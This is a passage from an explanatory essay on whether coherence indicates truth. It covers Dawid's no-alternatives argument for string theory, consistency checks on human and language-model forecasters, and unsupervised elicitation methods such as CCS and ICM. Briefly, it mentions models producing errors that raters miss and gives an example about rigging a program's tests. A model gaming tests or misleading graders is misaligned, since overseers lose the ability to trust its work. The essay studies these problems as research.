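According to string theory, the particles that make up the world are tiny vibrating strands and loops. In *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?*, Wolchover (2026) reports that it is still the most popular candidate for a single theory of all matter and forces, 58 years after it first appeared. Physicists want such a theory because quantum mechanics and Einstein's theory of gravity both pass every test but are very hard to combine. But the strings are probably too small for anyone ever to detect. *Realism and Ontology in Quantum Mechanics and String Theory* (2025) explains that nobody knows the theory's fundamental equations either, so physicists can't work out directly from its basic principles what we should observe.

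The philosopher Richard Dawid has tried to show that physicists can still have good reason to trust it. His 2013 book *String Theory and the Scientific Method* describes three arguments, which he restates in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017):

- **No alternatives.** Scientists have looked hard for another theory that solves the same problem and haven't found one.
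- **Unexpected explanations.** The theory also solves problems that nobody designed it to solve. String theory, for example, accounts for the entropy of some black holes.
- **Past success.** Similar theories in the same field have tended to pass their tests. Most physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism, which explains how some particles get their mass, long before experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012.

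Dawid thinks all three are evidence about how many theories could fit the facts. If there are very few, the one we have is more likely to be right. Unexpected explanations count as evidence because if a field has 100 problems and only two possible theories, each theory probably solves many of them, whereas if there are a million possible theories, there is no reason to expect a theory built for one problem to solve another.

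### How a failed search can be evidence

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, turned the first argument into a theorem. Their model has four parts. T is the claim that the theory is empirically adequate, meaning that it agrees with all past and future observations. This is weaker than being true. F is the fact that scientists haven't found an alternative. Y is the number of alternatives that exist, whether or not anyone has thought of them, and D is how difficult they are to find. The theorem makes five assumptions:

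1. If we knew how many alternatives exist, the failure to find one would tell us nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
2. The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
3. Having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
4. Having more alternatives never makes our theory more likely to be adequate.
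5. We aren't already certain how many alternatives there are, and the number makes some difference to both the search and the theory.

It follows that P(T | F) is greater than P(T). Write yᵢ for the probability that there are i alternatives, dⱼ for the probability of difficulty j, tᵢ for the probability that the theory is adequate if there are i alternatives, and fᵢⱼ for the probability that the search then fails. The proof comes down to

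P(T and F) − P(T) × P(F) = ½ × the sum of dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ)

over all values of i, j and k. More alternatives can only lower t and f, so the two brackets never have opposite signs, and the total is above zero. The result holds even if there may be infinitely many alternatives, as long as we aren't certain that there are.

The effect may be small, though. Suppose our theory has either no alternatives or nine, and exactly one of the possible theories is adequate. Suppose also that if there are nine alternatives, ours has a 1 in 10 chance of being adequate, and that the problem has an even chance of being too hard for today's scientists. If nine alternatives exist, scientists fail to find any of them 90 percent of the time when the problem is too hard and 10 percent of the time when it isn't.

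| Starting chance that there are no alternatives | Theory is adequate, before and after the failed search | Problem is too hard, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% → 26% | 50% → 83% |
| 50% | 55% → 70% | 50% → 63% |

In the top row, the failed search mainly suggests that scientists aren't able to solve the problem. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and Dawid says that none of his three arguments is significant alone. He relies on past success to move from something like the top row to something like the bottom one. If a field's theories keep passing their tests, there were probably few alternatives to them, and a lack of ability can't explain that success.

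### Objections and replies

The cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk warned in *Nature* in 2014 against exempting theories from experimental tests. They and others also objected that calling these arguments "confirmation" makes an untested theory sound established. Dawid answers that he uses the word as statisticians do, to mean only an increase in probability. He agrees that no theory in any field has ever been settled without empirical tests, and doesn't expect that to change. His reply answers the objection to the word but doesn't establish how large the increase is.

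Tushar Menon argues that this support is large only if we choose implausible starting probabilities for the number of alternatives. Dawid replies in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that suitable probabilities are plausible in a successful field. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof can't persuade anyone who didn't already believe in this kind of support. The mathematics is correct, but the table shows how much the result depends on the starting probabilities.

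The physicist Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival approach to quantum gravity, denies that string theory has no alternatives. *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) adds that any theory has "no alternatives" under suitable assumptions, and those assumptions may be wrong. For example, Kelvin's calculation had no serious rival as long as everyone assumed a rigid Earth. *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) argues for keeping many rival theories alive. Doing so would also strengthen Dawid's argument, because failing to find an alternative means little if few people are looking.

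The argument from past success depends on which theories count as similar. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) points out that Einstein kept checking general relativity against Mercury's orbit while he developed it, and that rival theories were available. String theorists have had no such check. The Higgs boson is a better precedent, but many physicists also expected the collider that found it to detect the extra particles predicted by supersymmetry, and it hasn't. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026) raises a related problem about naturalness, the idea that a good theory shouldn't need finely adjusted numbers. It argues that past successes support only the kind of naturalness that already had a good basis, not the kind in dispute.

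Recent work has tried to prove that there are no alternatives instead of searching for them. In *Strings from Almost Nothing*, Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025) studied scattering amplitudes, the formulas physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to bounce off one another in a given way. They first proved that any simple amplitude that obeys basic physical principles must have zeros at certain places. They then assumed that the amplitude falls off extremely fast at high energy and that it has no zeros except the required ones. The only formulas left were two that string theorists have known since around 1970.

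This result is striking, but it covers only the simplest approximation. Ordinary quantum field theories don't meet the assumption about high energy. Cheung and colleagues call the assumption about zeros their "least conservative", since extra zeros wouldn't make a theory inconsistent. *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* (2026) tries to derive more of the needed structure from what the theory implies at low energies. It finds strong evidence that string theory is the only option under its assumptions, but the argument still relies on a mathematical form that nobody has fully derived. Rovelli's objection applies to both papers, although they state their assumptions, which makes those assumptions easier to examine.

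In a more recent article, *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid says that string theorists were too optimistic in the 1990s about completing the theory. He still thinks it has a fairly high probability of being viable, and that the arguments for it are no weaker than they were 25 years ago. Even if he is right about the arguments, they have not yet been put to the kind of test that Perrin's passed, in which he had thirteen chances to get a number that didn't fit.

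### Why three cases aren't a success rate

Each of the three theories relied on an assumption that its coherence couldn't prove. Perrin assumed that a grain of resin behaves like a large molecule, Kelvin that the Earth is rigid, and string theorists that they haven't overlooked a better theory. Perrin's assumption mattered less because he could get nearly the same value for Avogadro's number from radium or the color of the sky, without using grains. Kelvin couldn't use his work on the Sun to check his assumption about the Earth's interior.

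But one success, one failure and one open case don't show that coherence works half the time. These cases are famous because they ended dramatically or people still argue about them. Suppose scientists found 100 untested theories very coherent, and 20 turned out to be right. If historians retell all 20 successes but only 5 of the 80 failures, readers will think that very coherent theories are right 80 percent of the time.

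Historians can also pick failures. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, as Kelvin failed to think of fusion. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, considers this a deep point about science that helps to explain its mixed record. Stanford's argument is a good reason for caution about string theory, but a list of failures doesn't give a rate either.

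To find one, we would need a list of claims people judged for coherence before anyone knew the answers, including those everyone has since forgotten. Such a list would be very hard to reconstruct for the history of physics, but forecasters produce one whenever they write down their probabilities.

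## Are more consistent forecasts more accurate?

Forecasters write down their probabilities before anyone knows the answers, so we can score a set of forecasts for consistency now and for accuracy later. This tests only part of coherence, because probabilities can be consistent even if the forecaster's reasons explain nothing. But it is a fairer test than the history of physics, because nobody can pick the cases after learning the answers.

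### Losing a bet whatever happens

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50 percent probability that it will rain tomorrow and a 60 percent probability that it won't. If she bets at those odds, she will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets cost her $1.10 and exactly one pays out, so she loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that someone can make a Dutch book against a set of probabilities if and only if they are inconsistent.

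Inconsistencies can be hard to spot. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models how a stock's price would change the next day. In one case, a model put the probability of a small fall at 40 percent, a small rise at 38.33 percent, and a small change in either direction at 81.67 percent. If a ticket on each outcome pays $1 and is priced at the model's probability, someone could buy tickets on the fall and the rise for 78.33 cents, sell a ticket on "either direction" for 81.67 cents, and keep the 3.34 cents, because the payouts always cancel.

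A forecaster who never bets may not care about this, but inconsistent forecasts are also less accurate than they could be. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 0.101 for the best language model in its sample.

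If the forecasts are 50 percent for rain and 60 percent for dry weather, the nearest consistent forecasts are 45 and 55 percent. This repair lowers the total squared error from 0.61 to 0.605 if it rains and from 0.41 to 0.405 if it stays dry. Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that such a repair lowers the total whatever happens, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends the proof to partial repairs. However, the gain can be tiny, and a single forecast can get worse, as the forecast of rain does here if it rains.

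Consistent forecasts can be very inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. We therefore need experiments to find out whether consistent forecasters are usually more accurate.

### Weighting people by consistency

In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues describe studies from 1987 to 1994 that found no reliable link between people's consistency and their accuracy. They argue that these studies were too small, and that opposite errors could cancel out in the consistency score but not in the accuracy score. Later studies did find a link, and superforecasters were more consistent than other forecasters.

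Researchers have also used consistency to decide how much weight to give each member of a group. Suppose Ruth and Sam judge who first walked on the Moon. Ruth gives Neil Armstrong 90 percent, Buzz Aldrin 10 percent and "one of the two" 100 percent. Sam gives 60, 50 and 70 percent, which is inconsistent because the first two figures should add up to the third. The nearest consistent figures are about 47, 37 and 83 percent. The more a person's answers must change to become consistent, the less weight that person gets. With one common formula and a fairly strong penalty, Sam gets a tenth of Ruth's weight, and their combined probability for Armstrong is 86 percent, compared with 68 percent under equal weights.

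Predd and colleagues found that weighting people by their consistency made a group's sports and economic forecasts more accurate (*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, 2008). Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues studied nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people about the 2008 US presidential election (*Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, 2011). Weighting each person by consistency and distance from the consensus significantly improved accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues reported gains of up to 30 percent over a simple average (*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, 2013).

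Collins and colleagues reanalyzed two of Karvetski's experiments, in which 58 students judged facts like the Moon landing, not future events. They first corrected the inconsistencies in everyone's answers, so that only the weighting could make a difference. The weighting cut the average error by up to 21.4 percent, though this was the best result from many combinations of formula and group size.

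Weighting answers by consistency worked better when the students answered related questions about 60 questions apart than when they answered them one after another, even though it is harder to be consistent with an answer given an hour ago. Collins and colleagues argue that anyone who understands the rules can make the answers add up when related questions come together, but when the questions are far apart, the people who stay consistent are mostly those who know the answer. A student's consistency on the other 59 topics was a much poorer guide to their accuracy on a given topic, which also suggests that consistency was mainly a sign of knowing about the topic.

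In other tasks, consistency helps to cause accuracy. In a second set of experiments, 2,858 people received statistics about two species of turtle and had to work out further probabilities from them. Weighting the answers by consistency cut the error by up to 38 percent. But the right answers followed from the statistics by Bayes's theorem, so people could be right just by following the rules of probability, whereas forecasters seldom have all the figures they need to do that.

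Four of these people answered 50 percent to everything, which made them consistent by accident. With the strongest weighting, some groups of 100 did worse than groups of 25, because a larger group was more likely to include one of the four. Karvetski and colleagues had earlier had the same problem with students who answered 50 percent when they didn't know, and got better results by leaving negations out of the consistency score.

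### Ten checks for language models

In 2023 Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed using consistency to test AI systems when nobody can check their answers. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made forecasts that broke simple rules, including the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100 percent. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested whether models that break such rules are less accurate.

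They scored each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee. In the rain example, the forecaster bought tickets at fixed prices. Here the price moves as the trader bets, which limits the profit. If p is the probability of an event and q the probability of its negation, the score is

−2 ln [ √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ]

If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.5 that an event will happen and 0.6 that it won't, the pair scores about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51 score only 0.0001. The formula is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the correct total of 1 by 0.1, but they score about 0.06, because the first implies an 11 percent chance that the event won't happen and the second only a 1 percent chance.

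Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They used 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions that a language model had written from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended. The researchers combined the questions into related groups and asked the models each question separately.

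The table shows how strongly each kind of inconsistency correlated with a worse Brier score, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The last column shows whether a forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question passes the check.

| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions | Does always answering 50% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
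| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
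| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Two-step conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

The conditional check was the best guide to accuracy. To pass it, a forecaster who gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of nomination and a 50 percent chance of winning the election if nominated must give a 20 percent chance to both happening. The check's correlation with accuracy was high on both sets of questions, though the figure of 0.92 may be partly luck because there were so few forecasters. The negation check did well on the platform questions but was worse than using no check on the news questions.

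A forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question and its negation passes the negation check perfectly without knowing anything about the questions. They also pass six of the other nine checks. On the news questions, the three checks they fail have an average correlation of 0.70 with the Brier score, compared with 0.03 for the seven they pass. A check may be a better guide to accuracy when forecasters can't pass it just by answering near 50 percent.

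Paleka and colleagues expect it to be hard to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. But a forecaster could pass all ten checks by treating every basic question as an independent coin toss, answering 50 percent to A, 25 percent to "A and B" and 75 percent to "A or B". These correlations therefore depend on models actually forecasting instead of following a rule like this.

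More capable models may also be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for inconsistency across all ten checks. A second inconsistency score, which measures how many standard deviations the answers are from a consistent set, had stronger correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

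### Newer models

Most of the models tested in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on two simple checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other. Simple checks may therefore no longer distinguish good models from very good ones.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models more thoroughly, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. For each of 100 cases, they asked 14 related questions about a stock's next daily change, each in a separate conversation, and calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee from all the answers together. This profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most consistent model to 20 cents for the least. The Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the rankings by consistency and accuracy were very similar, with a correlation of 0.91.

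Part of the link between consistency and accuracy is automatic, because inconsistency worsens the Brier score. Predd's proof implies that making the least consistent model's forecasts consistent would have improved its score by at least 0.003, whatever the stocks did. Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes, and a model that can reproduce those outcomes will be both accurate and consistent.

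The consistency of GPT-OSS-120B, the model the researchers studied most closely, depended heavily on how they asked the questions. Remarks such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made it less consistent. When they asked all 14 questions at once, its inconsistency almost disappeared, though it had no new information about the stock. Like the students, it could make its answers fit with each other when it was given the related questions together.

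FutureSearch, a company that offers AI forecasts, looked for forecasts that conflicted with common sense as well as logic. In its example, a model gives an 8 percent chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7 percent chance that it will invade Austria. These numbers break no rule of probability, but they imply an implausibly high chance, about 88 percent, that Austria will be invaded if Russia invades any such country. A language model reviewed each set of forecasts and changed the ones that didn't fit with the rest.

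FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* compared nine AI forecasters on 1,430 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. According to Epoch AI's *BTF-3*, the forecasters could search only a frozen copy of the internet, so they couldn't look the answers up. A reviewing model changed the most accurate forecaster's probabilities by an average of 0.96 percentage points per question and the least accurate one's by 2.04. The rankings by accuracy and by smallest average change had a correlation of 0.85. But the reviewing model makes its own predictions about Russia and Austria, so the size of its changes may partly measure how far a forecaster disagrees with another good forecaster.

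### Making forecasts consistent

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent would also make them more accurate. Their program asked the model a question and some related ones, found the consistent set of probabilities that best reconciled its answers, and used the adjusted answer to the original question as the forecast. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used to adjust them, especially negation, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

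This doesn't conflict with Predd's proof, which guarantees an improvement only in the total score for all the related questions. It does show that consistency that results from knowledge differs from consistency pursued as a goal. Someone who knows who first walked on the Moon gives consistent answers without trying. If we adjust a guesser's answers until they are consistent, he still doesn't know who it was, and we can no longer tell from his inconsistency that he was guessing.

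FutureSearch had more success, as its repairs improved the Brier scores of all nine forecasters by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. The company was testing its own product, but the result is plausible because its repairs used more than the rules of probability. Those rules alone would allow us to fix the forecasts about Russia by raising the chance of any invasion to 50 percent. Rejecting that fix requires knowing that an invasion of Austria is unlikely, so at least some of the gain probably comes from the reviewing model's background knowledge.

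Training a model to be consistent is riskier. Dragonevskiy trained a small language model on simple facts and penalized it for any guaranteed profit that a bettor could make from its answers. This nearly eliminated its inconsistency on negations, but in two of four runs, its accuracy on questions that required chaining comparisons fell to chance. Some failed models answered 50 percent to everything, while others gave confident, consistent answers unrelated to the truth. When Dragonevskiy added a penalty for inaccurate answers, eight of ten runs avoided this collapse. With both penalties, accuracy on new facts averaged 84.8 percent, compared with 83.2 percent with neither.

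That remedy needs questions with known answers, which we don't have for the distant future. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 consistency checks based on 900 questions that resolve by 2028, so that people can compare forecasters before the results are in. Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's stock returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found three to four times as much inconsistency as for the next day. FutureSearch considers consistency the best signal available today for such long-range questions. It may be right, but researchers have measured the link between consistency and accuracy in language models only on questions that resolved within months. Even on ten-year questions, a forecaster who gave every outcome a 50% probability would still get a perfect consistency score.

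## Can an AI system find true answers by seeking coherent ones?

Forecasters eventually learn how their questions turn out, but people also give AI systems questions whose answers nobody can check. Developers usually train a language model by giving it examples of good answers or by having people rate its answers. A model that learns to imitate people can repeat their mistakes, and one that learns to earn high ratings can produce errors the raters don't notice. Both problems get worse as the work becomes too hard for people to grade.

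Some researchers have therefore tried to avoid using grades. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes methods that reward a model for being confident, or for giving its most common answer to a repeated question. Other methods look for answers that fit together across many different questions. They assume that a model has already learned a lot about what is true from its training text, and that true answers form a pattern we can recognize without knowing any of them.

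### Contrast-Consistent Search

An early method of this kind is Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It takes a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and runs it through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Each time it records the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. A simple formula called a probe then turns the activations into a probability that each version is true. The researchers adjust the probe to make this total as small as possible over many questions:

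[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 50 percent to everything, so the second part penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero.

Across five language models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent when the models answered directly. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent. Putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt lowered one model's direct accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but did not lower the accuracy of CCS on the same model.

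Even a perfect CCS score doesn't show which group of answers is true, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the score unchanged. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment of the labels was more accurate.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved a mathematical form of the alternative systems objection, showing that a probe can get the best possible score for coherence without any connection to truth. The questions can be sorted into two groups by any rule, such as whether they contain an even number of words. If the probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for the first group, and does the reverse for the second, the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, which is all the best score requires.

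The pattern CCS finds depends on which is most prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues took prompts asking whether a film review was positive and added "Banana" to the end of half of them and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Many of the probes learned to detect the added word perfectly, and accuracy in classifying the reviews fell to chance. When the prompts instead included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion. CCS also gave much the same answers as a standard statistical method that ignores consistency, so the consistency requirement may have contributed little.

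One response is to require more consistency by training probes on many related claims at once, as Hess and Levine (2024) suggest in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*. For example, the probabilities of warm rain and cold rain would have to add up to the probability of rain. Farquhar and colleagues had already predicted that extra rules would exclude patterns like "Banana" but not Alice's beliefs, because a person's beliefs can obey the same rules as the truth. A model that predicts text by people with many different outlooks probably represents many such sets of beliefs.

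### Internal Coherence Maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried a richer kind of coherence. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a set of claims and looks for the true-or-false labels that get the highest score:

U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. For each claim, the program prompts the model with all the other claims and their labels, then takes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that claim's label. P is the sum of these logarithms, so it is never above zero. I is the number of pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α sets the weight of P relative to I.

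If the labels follow a pattern the model has learned, such as which sums are correct, each label should be easy to predict from the rest. This is close to Lewis's definition of coherence. But labeling every claim "true" also gives a high P, because the model can then predict each label without learning anything about the claims. I is meant to prevent this, since some of the claims contradict one another and so cannot all be true.

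Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Rigging a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than rigging a program's tests.

The first two can't both be true, and neither can the last two. The next table uses made-up probabilities to compare four of the sixteen possible sets of labels.

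| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | P | I | U if α = 1 | U if α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 | −102.2 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.3 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 | −240.8 |
| All true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 | −12.3 |

When α is 1, the sensible labels in the first row score highest. The third row is just as consistent, but no single idea of harmlessness fits its labels, so they are hard to predict from one another. When α is 50, labeling everything "true" scores highest, because its slightly higher P is multiplied by 50 while the two contradictions still subtract only 2 points. Similarly, we convicted both John and Bill of the same robbery when we gave the contradiction too little weight.

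Wen and colleagues did start with α at 50, and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30. They found that maximizing U still left many contradictions, so they made the program repair these directly as well. Like ECHO, it can't try every possibility, so it builds up a good set of labels step by step:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another claim, favoring unlabeled ones that are logically related to claims with labels. The program can also return to a claim it has already labeled, and so correct earlier mistakes.
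3. Give the claim the label that the model finds most probable, given all the other labels.
4. If the new label contradicts an existing one, compare the consistent ways of labeling the two claims and choose the one with the highest U.
5. Keep the changes if U has risen. If U has fallen by an amount d, keep them with probability e^(−d/T).

T starts at 10 and gradually falls. The program has a 61 percent chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 5 at the start, but only an 8 percent chance once T is down to 2. Accepting some bad changes early on helps it move on from a poor set of labels that no single change would improve. After the search, the researchers train the model on the final labels or include them in its prompt.

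### Results without correct answers

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with two versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.1. They compared it with using labels from outside the model, which came from people for the preference task and were the correct answers for the other tasks. The table gives percent accuracy on new examples.

| Task | ICM | Outside labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
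| Is this answer true? (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Is this solution to a school math problem correct? | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0 | 65.5 (from people) | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7 | 80.5 | 77.0 | – |

The last task is the most relevant to answers that people can't grade. Five people who tried it were right 60 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for ICM. The researchers could check the answers because the bloggers had reported their own gender. Wen and colleagues also used ICM in place of human ratings to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant did as well on average as one trained with human ratings, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

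The researchers compared ICM's labels with other sets that were equally accurate but had randomly placed errors. ICM's labels led to better results, so their accuracy alone doesn't explain why they work well. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) found the same on four datasets of people's differing opinions and preferences. On two opinion surveys the advantage was about eight points, and on one of these the equally accurate but less coherent labels were no better than no labels. So coherent labels are good at conveying a pattern to a model. This doesn't show that the pattern is true, since coherent labels could presumably convey a false one just as well.

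ICM's developers also designed a task for it to fail. They made pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and counted that poem as the better one. ICM did no better than chance, because how the model rates poems has nothing to do with the sun. Someone with an unusual preference like this has to tell the model about it.

### Simpler methods and a failed replication

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had trouble reproducing these results in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. When they ran the published program on the preference task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75 percent, then collapsed to about 46 percent before the program had finished labeling 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy reached about 65 percent, then fell to 60. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings matched their own. The researchers could see the collapse only because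 they had the correct answers. Someone using ICM for its intended purpose would be working without them and would not know when to stop.

They also found that much simpler methods do nearly as well. In one of these, bootstrapping, the model labels some claims, the program puts those labels in the prompt for the next round, and the process repeats. On the preference task, a single example with a random label was enough to bring the model within one point of its score with correct labels. Much of the improvement on that task therefore seems to come from showing the model what kind of answer to give, which doesn't require coherence.

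ICM's result on common misconceptions may be too high for another reason. Some questions had several conflicting answers that were all false, and the consistency check required these answers to have the same label. One obviously false answer therefore revealed that the others were false too. A real test of consistency could not use this rule, because applying it requires knowing in advance which answers are false.

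### When truth isn't the most prominent pattern

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual tests are too easy. In most of them, truth is the most prominent pattern, about half of the claims are true, and every question has an answer that the model can give. They built tests without these advantages and tried CCS, bootstrapping and several other methods on them. They did not test ICM, which is very slow, and treated bootstrapping as a faster substitute whose labels are about as accurate.

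In one test, each math problem came with two solutions, one right and one wrong, and a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the solution's tense by less than 2, probably because these features stand out less to the model than a professor's opinion.

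The researchers also used statements by politicians and others, and asked in the prompt whether each was factually correct. All but one of the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. These labels were still coherent, because the methods find whichever coherent pattern is most prominent in the model. That pattern is the truth only if the model represents truth more prominently than anything else, which it seems to do for arithmetic but not for political claims.

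A second problem is that the things we most want to detect may be rare. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could rank malicious sequences of computer commands above safe ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, only one method scored above 0.75. It had learned from easy questions with known answers, which asked which of two numbers is greater. This method scored 0.87 with the larger of two models but 0.67 with the smaller.

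To test questions without a correct answer, the researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the math and unsure about the opinions. They measured the share of the variation in a method's scores that came from the math, which is 50 percent if the method treats both kinds of claim alike. That share was below 60 percent for every method that worked without correct labels for these claims. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the same researchers' summary, bootstrapping ended up labeling every politically liberal answer as correct. We should expect this from a search for coherence, because a consistent political outlook makes each label easy to predict from the others.

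Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies: combining many probes, in the hope that at least one had found the truth, and adding some training on easy questions with known answers. One way of combining probes did recover factual accuracy from the political statements. But that method failed, as did most of the other combinations, when the task was to find sexually explicit comments and toxic comments stood out more. The remedies sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may go unnoticed, because people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check against.

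### Why might coherence work at all?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of how a model can improve without outside help. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to all of them together:

coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁ and a₂) + …

In their example, 30 percent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one. The rest are split evenly among four other combinations, such as mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries, at 17.5 percent each. Mayonnaise isn't the most popular sauce for either food. On burgers, for instance, 35 percent of people use mustard. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable combination, and therefore the most coherent.

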